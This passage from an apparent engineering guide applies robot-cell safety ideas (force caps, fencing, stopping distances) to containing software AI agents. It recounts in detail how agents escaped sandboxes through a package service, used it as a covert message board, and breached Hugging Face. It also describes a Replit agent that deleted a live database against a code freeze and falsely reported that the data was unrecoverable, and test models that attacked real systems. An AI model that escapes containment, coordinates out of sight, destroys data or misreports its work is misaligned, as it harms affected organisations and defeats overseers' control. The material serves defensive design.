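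A clamped hand cannot move away, so the calculation treats its mass as infinite, which makes the combined mass equal to the robot's full 15 kilograms. The table compares these cases with a blow to the back, which has a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 40 kilograms.

| Contact with the 15 kg arm | Force limit | Combined mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.58 kg | 1.35 m/s |
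| Hand, clamped for under half a second | 280 N | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s |
| Hand, clamped for longer | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.13 m/s |
| Back, free to move | 420 N | 10.9 kg | 0.68 m/s |

The back tolerates more force than the hand, but a robot that could hit the back may move only half as fast, because the back is too heavy to be pushed aside easily. The layout of the cell matters even more. If the integrator removes a fixture that could trap a hand, the permitted speed rises about tenfold, with no change to the robot.

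### Checking the force

The formula only estimates the force, and its estimates are poor for a clamped hand. Kirschner and colleagues drove the four robots into a measuring device at the speeds the formula allowed for a clamped hand. One of them, moving at 0.28 metres per second, should have produced 280 newtons, but it produced 427 at one position and 292 at another. The real force also depends on the arm's posture, how quickly the robot senses the collision and how fast it brakes. For the back, the formula usually predicted too much force.

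Integrators therefore have to measure contact forces. The device that Svarny and colleagues used contains a spring as stiff as the back of the hand, with a damping pad that imitates soft tissue. It starts recording when the force reaches 20 newtons and takes 1,000 readings a second for five seconds. The tester compares the peak force with the limit for brief contact, and any lasting force with the limit for clamping. OSHA wants integrators to test every expected contact this way before the customer accepts the cell.

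Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measuring three contact points and two body parts takes just over five hours, so remeasuring after a minor change to a cell can take a working day. Measuring can also allow a robot to move faster. Svarny and colleagues found cases in which a robot could move up to four times as fast as the formula allowed and still meet the force limits.

### Giving an agent less power

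For a software agent, the equivalent of a weak arm is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Like a robot, an agent can be made weak by design, for example by giving it a database account that has no right to delete anything. It can also be made weak by control, with a filter in the harness that looks for deletion commands. Where both are possible, the restricted account is the better choice, because the filter has to recognise every form a deletion command can take.

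The simplest restriction is read-only access, which suits logs, bug reports and tests. Short-lived credentials expire after, say, an hour, so a key the agent leaves in a log file soon stops working. But they do little against a mistake the agent makes during the task. The agent in what appears to be the PocketOS case deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company, according to lifeof_jer's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

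If an agent must be able to change things, the company can cap how much it changes. Robot researchers use a similar limit called a *virtual energy tank*. Zanella and colleagues describe it as a software account from which the controller draws energy to drive the arm. The designer starts the account with less energy than would hurt someone in a collision, and once it is empty, the controller can't add any more energy to the arm.

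The difficulties with energy tanks also apply to an agent's budget. A tank that is too small runs out before the task is finished, while one that is too large never restricts anything. Even a well-sized tank can release its energy dangerously fast, so newer designs limit the rate as well as the total. An agent likewise needs a cap for each task and another for each minute or hour. Any agents it starts should draw on the same budget, or it could exceed the cap by delegating.

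The company can also make actions reversible. With staged writes, the agent's changes go into a holding area, and a separate program applies them later. An email might wait ten minutes in an outbox, and a "deleted" record might stay hidden for 30 days before the system erases it. This takes storage and slows the work, and privacy law may require the company to erase some records sooner. Backups are the last resort and belong in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't open.

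For the bug-fixing agent, the limits might look like this. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the agent uses | Limit | How to undo a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Can change one project, on a separate copy; cannot merge changes into the main version | Discard the copy |
| Tests and bug reports | Read-only | Nothing to undo |
| Test database | Can change or delete 100 records per task, and no more than 20 a minute | Restore the snapshot taken before the task |
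| Money for computing | $20 per bug and $200 a day, after which the provider refuses further charges | None, so the cap is the most the company can lose |
| Credentials | Valid for one task and at most one hour | Cancel them early |
| Live system and backups | No credentials | Nothing to undo |

The bug-fixing agent can still do its whole job within these limits. Systems outside the agent (the code repository, the database and the computing provider) have to enforce them. Limits in a settings file that the agent could edit would be no stronger than a line in its prompt.

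### What limits would have changed at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business forum SaaStr, was nine days into building an app with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosted the app's database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction several times. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to the Greek Courier (2025), the lost records covered 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

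The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) says Lemkin recovered it manually, but a post by Lemkin that LatestLY reproduces says Replit's rollback function worked.

The code freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. The platform could have enforced it by replacing the agent's credential with a read-only one when the freeze began. The database would then have rejected the deletion, regardless of why the agent attempted it.

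Separate databases for development and live use would have helped even without a freeze, because the agent could then have destroyed only test data. Capping deletions at 100 records would have saved about 96% of the roughly 2,400 records. But the cap would have to count records rather than commands, since one command can delete an entire table.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and chose much the same remedies. The Stack quotes him as saying Replit had begun to separate development and live databases automatically, "to prevent this categorically", and was working on staging environments, where developers test changes before they go live. Fortune also reports better rollback and a planning-only mode that lets users discuss a project with the agent without risking their code. Separating the databases matters most, because it works even when the agent ignores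 its instructions.

Replit already had backups, so the data loss was temporary. But a user who believed the agent's report might have given up on the data. People need to be able to check whether recovery is possible, and start it, without relying on what the agent tells them.

### No table of tolerances for digital harm

The integrator of a robot cell can look up a limit of 280 newtons for a blow to the hand, because human hands are much alike and a harder blow does more harm. No comparable table exists for software, where the harm from losing data depends on what the data contains. Losing 100 records is a nuisance if they are test results but may be fatal if they list hospital patients' allergies.

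A company can still set its own tolerance and calculate a cap from it, as the robot formula calculates a speed limit from a pain threshold. Suppose it takes three minutes to re-enter a lost record by hand, and the company can spare one person for an eight-hour day. It can tolerate the loss of 160 records, and the cap should be lower than that. This works for losses that the company can count and repair. Backups and staged writes are important because they make a cap useful for more kinds of damage.

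Caps fail when a small action has a large effect. Limiting a robot's speed and force limits the injury it can cause, because a blow can't carry more energy than the robot's motion and motors supply. The size of a software command doesn't limit its consequences in this way. An agent could make a private store of files public by changing one setting, without exceeding any cap on records or spending. The company has to find such settings in its risk assessment and deny the agent access to them.

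Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together. The robot limits apply to each contact separately, and Behrens and colleagues waited at least 45 seconds between clamping tests so that one would not affect the next. An agent may take thousands of actions without a pause. A running total deals with repeated purchases or deletions, but not with different actions that do harm only in combination. For example, an agent might combine a name from one file, an address from another and a clinic appointment from a third into a private profile that no single file contained.

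### Grading actions by whether someone can undo them

Without a table of tolerances, some designers sort actions by whether anyone can reverse them. The simplest version has two grades, as in the system at the Advanced Photon Source, where a person can confirm irreversible actions while routine ones go ahead.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes a more flexible limit called an "autonomy envelope", which shrinks when conditions get worse. The envelope consists of a level of autonomy, a set of permitted actions and tools, and a maximum run before the next checkpoint. The paper's example is a service robot in a care setting, but the idea would also suit Lemkin's code freeze, because declaring the freeze would have reduced the permitted actions to reading and planning. The proposal does not include a scale of harm, so someone still has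 to decide which actions belong in the envelope.

Grading actions by reversibility is difficult because the same action may be reversible in one deployment and not in another. Whether a deletion is reversible depends on the backups, and an email is reversible only while it waits in the outbox. A tool's developer therefore can't assign a permanent grade to "delete" or "send". The integrator has to grade each action for a particular deployment and revise the grade when the backups or the email delay change.

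Reading is the action most likely to get too low a grade, because it changes nothing and so looks reversible. But an agent can pass on whatever it reads, in an email, a web search or a public bug report. The company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot make a customer's leaked medical history private again. Network boundaries can block some of these routes, but it is safer if the agent never has the information. This is another reason to put only invented records on the bug-fixing agent's test server, so that even publishing the entire test database would reveal nothing about a real customer.

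## Enclosing the workspace

Many jobs need a robot arm too strong for anyone to touch safely, so the integrator keeps people and the arm apart by limiting where the arm can go and guarding the area around it. Companies that run software agents build similar enclosures out of sandboxes and network rules. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of one through an opening that OpenAI had deliberately made to let supplies in, and broke into another company's systems.

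### Four spaces around a robot

OSHA defines the *maximum space* as everything that any part of the robot, including the gripper and whatever it holds, could reach at the limits of the robot's design. Limiting devices confine the robot to a part of this called the *restricted space*, and the robot uses a smaller part, the *operating space*, while running its program. Guards or sensors protect the *safeguarded space*. In an ordinary cell, nobody may enter the safeguarded space while the robot is running automatically.

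Suppose the arm in the box-stacking cell can turn all the way round and reach 3 metres with a box in its gripper. Seen from above, the gripper's maximum space is a circle of about 28 square metres. The conveyor and the pallet are a quarter-turn apart, so the program uses only about 7 square metres. To save floor space, the integrator fits switches that cut the power if the arm turns 15 degrees past either end of its route. Because the arm is heavy, it may travel another 15 degrees before it stops. The restricted space extends to where the arm comes to rest, so it is a sector of 150 degrees, or about 12 square metres.

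The enclosed space also has to include the area that the back of the arm moves through. In one of OSHA's example accidents, a worker walked into a robot's restricted space during automatic operation, and the back end of the arm pinned the worker against a post. The guarding had a gap that let someone in without stopping the robot. The post, a "safety pole" in the accident report, had created a place where the arm could crush someone.

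The fence has to stand some distance outside the restricted space because people can put their fingers through wire mesh. Axelent's *Robot safety*, a guide from a fence manufacturer, specifies at least 120 millimetres. ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells* gives 200 millimetres for mesh with openings of 40 by 40 millimetres.

### Limiting devices and guards

A limiting device may be a solid block or pin at one of the arm's main joints, a limit switch, or safety-rated software from the robot's manufacturer. All three work independently of the arm's program, so a programming mistake cannot move the boundary.

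Some integrators want to save space by letting the fence stop the arm. ABB quotes an older edition of ISO 10218 that allowed this if the risk assessment set requirements for the fence's strength and how far it could bend. The 2025 edition, as Axelent quotes it, rules this out wherever the robot could deform the fence dangerously. Customers point to fences that have withstood impacts of 2,000 joules, the energy of 250 kilograms moving at 4 metres per second. Axelent replies that fences are "meant to keep people out, not the robot in", so the arm should stop well short of the fence even when something has gone wrong.

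The simplest guard is a fence with an interlocked gate. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and the robot stops if anything breaks one of them. A laser scanner monitors an area of floor, while an overhead 3D camera can monitor a whole cell. These sensors don't physically block anyone, so they help only if the robot can stop before the person reaches it. Axelent warns integrators to plan for someone walking through a light curtain and standing undetected on the far side.

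Designers of guards also have to account for people who try to get round them. ISO (2017) recommends laying out loading stations so that people have less motivation to defeat the safeguards. In the box-stacking cell, operators who can clear most jams from outside have less reason to climb the fence.

### Openings and neighbouring cells

Boxes have to enter the cell and full pallets have to leave it, and any opening that fits a pallet also fits a person. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, advises guarding every input and output where a conveyor links robot cells. But an ordinary light curtain would stop the robot each time a pallet went through. Integrators solve this with *muting*, which switches the curtain off for part of the robot's cycle, from when sensors on the conveyor recognise a pallet until it has passed.

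Muting relies on the sensors distinguishing a pallet from a person. Someone who walks out beside the pallet, or rides on it, may pass through while the curtain is off, so the integrator makes the opening barely larger than the load. ISO's 2025 standard has separate clauses on muting and material flow, and an annex on the points where material enters and leaves. The Minnesota worker killed by a pallet lift had also gone in through an opening, the only one without an interlock.

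OSHA warns that the restricted spaces of neighbouring cells may overlap, so one robot can hit a worker who is repairing the other. Locking out the robot under repair does not protect the worker from the other one. The integrator can put a fence between the cells or connect their safeguards so that opening either gate stops both robots.

### The same spaces around an agent

All four spaces have a rough counterpart for software agents.

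| Space | Box-stacking robot | Software agent | Bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Everywhere the arm, gripper and box could go | Everything its network and credentials could reach, directly or through other systems | The company network and the internet, if it runs on a developer's ordinary computer |
| Restricted | The sector within which the arm always stops | What technical controls allow | One project, the test server and a store of vetted packages |
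| Operating | The route between conveyor and pallet | What the task needs | The files, tests and packages for one bug |
| Safeguarded | The area inside the fence | The area inside a monitored boundary | A separate part of the network, with an alarm for any unexpected connection |

The margin between a robot's arm and its fence is worth copying for software agents. An agent that gets past its limits should first reach a place that holds nothing valuable and where any activity sets off an alarm. If the next machine holds the customer database, the alarm comes too late to protect it.

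An arm's maximum space is in its data sheet, but a team has to work out an agent's for itself. It can list every system the agent connects to, then everything those systems connect to, until the list stops growing. The bug-fixing agent's package store may be able to download from the internet. The code repository may pass the agent's changes to a build server, which runs them automatically. If the build server also holds the key to the live system, the agent's code will run on the same server as that key, even though the agent has no credential for the live system. A list of the agent's own tools and credentials would not show either route.

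### Which software barriers are independent

Companies usually build the restricted space from a few standard parts. A *container* gives a program its own files and its own view of the computer, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on that computer. A *virtual machine* imitates an entire computer with its own kernel, so the code inside has fewer points of contact with the real one. An *outbound allowlist* permits network connections only to listed destinations. *Credential scope* is the set of actions that a key or password permits.

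To judge how independent the safeguards are, the team can assume that the agent has taken full control of the environment it runs in, and check which safeguards would still work.

| Barrier | What enforces it | Would it still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | No |
| Firewall inside the sandbox | The agent's own environment | No, because the agent could turn it off |
| Container | The shared kernel | Only if the agent finds no usable flaw in the kernel |
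| Virtual machine | Software on the host computer | Probably, since there is less for the agent to attack |
| Allowlist on a separate gateway | Network equipment elsewhere | Yes, but a permitted service may pass on the agent's requests |
| Credential scope | The system that accepts the credential | Yes, unless the agent finds a better credential |

A gateway allowlist and a narrow credential are the software controls most like the steel pin that limits how far a robot's joint can move. But each has an exception, and OpenAI's agents found both exceptions.

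### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container, with separate controls on its network connections and no direct access to the internet. The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service it ran internally. Artifactory could download from the internet, and many runs shared the same credential for it.

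The trouble began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential let them write files, so they did not have to break anything. By 26 May, agents had also got Artifactory to send requests to the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this around then. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who dealt with a security incident in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

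On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The agents continued until their activity made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July.

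Responders then discovered an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent was on the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July.

The agents had used further, previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to send requests out through its internet connection. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

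Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters, and OpenAI began shutting the test down. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July.

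### The package service as an opening

Artifactory was this enclosure's equivalent of a conveyor opening. It was there to bring packages in, and the network controls let its traffic through, much as a muted light curtain lets a pallet through. Rapid7, a security company, argues that any package mirror between a capable agent and the internet becomes part of the security boundary. The repairs of 5 and 6 July fixed particular flaws, but agents could still reach a service that could itself reach the internet, which was what had made those flaws dangerous.

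A safer opening would let material through in one direction only. Staff could fill a package store from outside, check the contents, and give the agents read-only access to a copy with no internet connection. The agents would then have had no connection to use, and leaving messages would have been much harder. An agent that needs a new package would have to wait for someone to add it, but that drawback seems minor for the bug-fixing agent, which mostly uses the same packages every day.

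Artifactory also connected sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Each agent had its own sandbox, but what one agent learned about getting out was soon available to the others. The robot rule for neighbouring cells applies here, so the team should assess sandboxes that share a writable service as one enclosure.

The alert of 27 June shows a different weakness, because the monitoring worked but left people to decide what to do. A robot stops when someone opens the gate, without waiting for anyone to judge whether stopping is necessary. The alert was also unusually hard for staff to interpret, since a test of hacking ability is likely to produce network scans. OpenAI has since set deadlines for responding to such alerts and is developing tools to halt runs faster.

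### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and restricted outbound connections to a small set of approved destinations. Under its new rules, high-risk runs may not reach the internet, even through another service. The only exception is a cached copy of web content, which some work requires. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these runs can use, and adding controls to stop a run, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network boundary.

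High-risk code now has to run inside virtual machines with two layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure. The outer layer can still block an agent after the inner one fails, as it did during the incident. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machines that hosted their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent got out only by going through Artifactory.

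Two layers are therefore better than one, as long as they don't share exceptions. If both allow traffic to the same package service, a flaw in that service defeats both. OpenAI's decision to treat supporting services as part of the boundary matters more than the number of layers.

### Anthropic's open path

Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (April 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to try to leave a restricted sandbox. The model got out, reached the internet, contacted a researcher and published details of what it had done. Because the model was told to escape, the test shows that it was capable of this but gives little evidence about what it would do unprompted.

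Anthropic found the other cases after OpenAI's disclosure, when it reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, its models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were looking for hidden information in fictional companies' networks. Their prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

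In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised at some point in each run that the target was real, but continued. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

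In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that the model never reached those systems and had no information that they existed, because they fetched the package themselves. A robot cell has the same kind of exit where finished pallets leave, but a pallet does not normally injure anyone once it is out. Anything an agent publishes can still do harm after the agent has stopped, so the list of openings should include the places where it can publish.

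Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend. That is right about the enclosure, since the prompt described a barrier that nobody had built. The prompt may also have removed some protection, because the models used it as a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An integrator does the equivalent by driving the arm to its limits before anyone relies on them.

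But the models' behaviour did affect how much harm followed. One model stopped when it recognised a real target, one carried on, and Mythos 5 formed a correct suspicion but then dismissed it. Because their responses varied so much, no company should rely on a model to notice that its enclosure is missing.

### A sandbox has to keep the agent in

A robot's fence keeps people away from the arm, while limiting devices restrict how far the arm can move. A sandbox does the job of a limiting device, though people often compare it to a cage. It should therefore meet the same standard and work whatever the program does. For the same reason, the practices of using independent boundaries and checking every opening also apply to agents.

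Engineers know a robot arm's mass and top speed, so they can calculate the hardest blow that a limiting device such as a steel pin will have to take. No similar calculation exists for a sandbox. The arm hits the pin only by accident and does not then try another angle, whereas an agent can keep trying different routes out, and a more capable model may find one that an earlier model missed.

Training can make the problem worse. OpenAI found that its research model had sometimes earned rewards in training by probing the systems around it, and that this behaviour became more common during one training run. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use. A robot doesn't move differently because its fence had a gap, but a model can learn from a gap in its training environment to look for more.

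The assumption of fixed reach also fails for software agents. If the integrator fits the box-stacking arm with a gripper 10 centimetres longer, the arm's maximum space grows by about 7%, and the new edge is easy to calculate. But a software agent may find a single password during its work that opens an entire company's systems. The 14 credentials that led into Hugging Face were not on any list of what OpenAI had given its agents.

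A company can rely less on that list by treating the network boundary as the main limit. A stolen password for an outside service is useless to an agent that cannot connect to it. The bug-fixing agent can have this protection because it works only on internal systems. An agent that needs the open web cannot be isolated this way, and its operator should assume it will find credentials it was not meant to have. The operator can still block the agent from logging in or uploading to unapproved sites, though this too will stop some legitimate work.

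ISO's advice about reducing the motivation to defeat safeguards is also useful for agents. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The May notes likewise began with a task that the agent could not complete because a file was missing. OpenAI cannot delete every unsolved task, because a test of new abilities needs some that earlier models failed. It can remove impossible tasks and reward agents for reporting that they are stuck, and it has started training models to report this. This may make agents less likely to test the boundary, but it depends on the model's behaviour, so the boundary still has to hold when the training fails.

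## Keeping enough time to intervene

Some jobs require people to walk up to a robot while it is working, so the integrator can't fence it off completely. Safety depends on stopping the arm before the person reaches it. Similarly, when a software agent gets past a boundary, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, a company has to stop the agent before the damage becomes irreversible. Robot engineers can calculate how much warning they need, and some of that calculation also works for agents.

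### How far away a person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it always halts before a person can reach it. A factory can then use an ordinary strong arm instead of one built for contact with people. Arms built for contact can cost 50% to over 100% more, according to *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario*.

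Suppose the integrator of the box-stacking cell replaces one side of the fence with a laser scanner so that staff can fetch full pallets. In the arrangement OSHA describes, the arm slows down when someone enters an outer zone and stops if they come closer. It can start again once everyone has left. Someone who only passes through the outer zone therefore slows the arm for a few seconds without stopping it. OSHA also says that if safety depends on the arm moving slowly, a safety function has to monitor its speed. Marvel and Norcross's *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assigns the work of watching for people to external observer systems, which are separate from the arm.

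The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 gives the distance at which the arm must start to stop as a sum, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reproduces:

*S*<sub>p</sub> = *S*<sub>h</sub> + *S*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

*S*<sub>h</sub> is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops. *S*<sub>r</sub> is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and *S*<sub>s</sub> is its braking distance. *C* allows for the person's hand or arm reaching past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. In the 2025 standard, ISO requires integrators to follow the annex on separation distance but not the one on contact forces.

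Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 metres before the arm stops. The arm, moving at 1.0 metre per second, travels 0.10 metres before it brakes and 0.20 metres while braking. With 0.15 metres for the three allowances, the total is 1.25 metres. The table compares this with a slower arm and with a system that reacts twice as fast.

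| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 0.5 m/s | Arm at 1.0 m/s, faster sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.80 m | 0.48 m | 0.72 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Braking distance | 0.20 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| Allowances | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Total | 1.25 m | 0.73 m | 1.12 m |

Halving the arm's speed greatly shortens the safe distance because, with steady braking, it halves the stopping time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. The person also has less time to walk towards the arm before it stops. The safe distance changes constantly because it depends on the speed and direction of both the arm and the person, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* points out. The same paper puts the uncertainty in the robot's own position at about a tenth of a millimetre, so nearly all the measurement error is in the person's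 position.

Functional safety standards require the times in the formula to be worst cases that include the longest time the software can take and allow for hardware faults, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. If a system that uses a neural network to detect people in camera images usually reacts within 0.1 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, using the worst case increases the distance in the example from 1.25 to 2.29 metres. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* splits the delay into capturing the image, running the network and making the decision, so that engineers can set a limit on each. The paper also allows for one and a half times the arm's longest braking distance.

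### Time instead of distance

For an agent, the quantity to protect is time. An intervention succeeds if

*T*<sub>detect</sub> + *T*<sub>decide</sub> + *T*<sub>stop</sub> < *T*<sub>harm</sub>

*T*<sub>detect</sub> runs from the agent's first suspicious action until a monitor has alerted someone. *T*<sub>decide</sub> is how long that person takes to decide whether to act, and *T*<sub>stop</sub> is how long it takes to halt the agent and everything it has started. *T*<sub>harm</sub> is the time the agent needs, counted from the same suspicious action, to do irreversible damage. The agent keeps working throughout, so its stopping distance, the number of actions it completes before it stops, is its rate of action multiplied by the sum of the first three times.

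In August 2026 OpenAI set targets for two of these steps. Its monitoring systems examine the agents' written reasoning and actions, and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Suppose the monitor needs five minutes to detect the activity and the shutdown takes another five. The whole response then takes 70 minutes. The July incident gives a rough rate of actions: Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions over a little under 108 hours, an average of 163 an hour. At that rate, the agents would complete about 190 more actions before they stopped. The true number could be much higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered and the agents did not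 work at a constant pace.

Whether 190 actions are too many depends on what the agents can do with them. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to go from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. A 70-minute response would have stopped them partway, although it would not have undone the initial break-in. But in the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. A 70-minute response is more than 460 times too slow for that, and no reasonable improvement in paging staff would make it fast enough.

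OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff would have had time to deliberate for an hour. But this is OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, and the page would have helped only if staff had then stopped the run, which they did not do after the June alert. Under the new rule, staff must pause the run unless they can show that the alert is false. This is probably a bigger improvement than the deadlines, because it covers cases where staff are unsure.

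The targets are still much looser than the times in a robot calculation. They are goals rather than the worst-case times that the robot formula requires, and the first 30 minutes start only once monitoring has flagged the activity. A paged employee may be asleep or out of reach. OpenAI is working on a system that automatically ends a test if nobody responds within a short time, which would limit how long the decision could take.

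The shutdown can also take longer than five minutes. In July, OpenAI stopped the active test runs shortly after investigating the alert, but it did not report all work with the research model's family shut down until 23 July. It then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. An operator who wants a reliable figure for *T*<sub>stop</sub> has to rehearse the shutdown and time it, just as an integrator measures how long a loaded robot arm takes to stop.

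### Slowing the agent down

A company that can't respond faster can make the agent slower. A *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given time, and the company can calculate it from the loss it can tolerate and the time it needs to respond:

maximum rate = tolerable number of actions / response time

For example, if the company that could re-enter 160 lost records in a day needed 70 minutes to respond, it would have to limit the agent to about two deletions a minute. The bug-fixing agent's limit of 20 deletions a minute would allow 1,400 in that time, and only its separate cap of 100 deletions per task would prevent this. Without the cap, staff would have to stop the agent within eight minutes to keep the loss to 160 records.

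OSHA's rule about monitoring the arm's speed applies here too. As with the caps on spending and deletions, a system outside the agent has to enforce the limit, and a single limit has to cover all the agents together. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel in July, so a separate limit of two actions a minute for each agent would have allowed the group 2,400 actions a minute.

Rate limits delay harmless actions as well as harmful ones. They cause the least disruption when applied to actions that an agent rarely needs to repeat quickly, such as sending emails, deleting records or creating accounts. Like other caps, they do nothing to prevent a single destructive action such as the PocketOS deletion.

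### Tightening limits near sensitive systems

Robot engineers divide the floor into zones so that the arm doesn't always have to run slowly. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, the arm runs at full speed while people are far away, slows when someone enters a warning zone, and stops when they come closer. An agent's operator could divide computer systems in the same way. The bug-fixing agent could work at full speed on its own copy of the code. When it used a service shared with other agents, such as the package store, a gateway could slow its requests and send unusual ones to a reviewer. Any attempt to connect to the live system would end the session.

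Decoys can serve as sensors in the warning zone. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research systems. A simple one might be a file of false passwords that no legitimate task requires. If an agent opens this file first, it triggers an alarm before it has obtained a real password.

The agent's history can also justify tighter limits. OpenAI found that the longer a model could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the message board. An operator could require a check after, say, an hour without progress. This would sometimes interrupt an agent that was close to an honest solution, but reviewing one long run takes much less work than investigating a break-in.

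Zones are less disruptive than a general speed limit because they leave most work unaffected. But they work only if the operator knows which systems are sensitive and an agent has to pass through the outer zone to reach the inner one. The team that traced the bug-fixing agent's possible routes in the risk assessment could use their list of routes to place the zones. If the list missed a route, such as a build server that holds the key to the live system, an agent taking that route would not trigger the warning.

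### Holding an action until someone has checked it

The operator can also hold a risky action back until a person or another program has approved it. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a mode called auto-review, in which a second model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs. The reviewer blocks the call or prompts the user to confirm it. The July tests ran without this mode. In preliminary experiments on records of the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

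Holding a request means that the people watching an agent do not have to react faster than it acts. The harness does not pass the request to the tool until a check is finished, so the action has no effect in the meantime, whether the check takes a second or a day. If PocketOS's hosting company had held deletion requests in this way, the deletion that took nine seconds would not have begun until the check was finished.

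The delay depends on how many actions the operator holds for review and who checks them. Suppose fixing a bug takes 200 actions, five of which are risky. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each risky action, the agent waits 50 minutes. A reviewing model that takes five seconds per action would add only 25 seconds, or about 17 minutes if it checked all 200. The model is faster but may make mistakes. It would have stopped "most" of the dangerous actions in July, but would have let some through.

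Holding only the risky actions also requires someone to identify them correctly, because an action wrongly graded as harmless goes ahead without being held. Approvals can go out of date. If a person approves deleting an empty customer account at noon and the customer adds records at one o'clock, a deletion at two o'clock does harm that nobody approved. The tool should therefore check, immediately before acting, that the conditions of the approval still hold.

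For the bug-fixing agent, holding is the best choice for the few actions that could do lasting damage, because a late bug fix rarely hurts anyone. Holding suits fast-moving physical systems less well, since a self-driving car that waits for approval before steering around an obstacle may hit it.

### Predicting trouble before it happens

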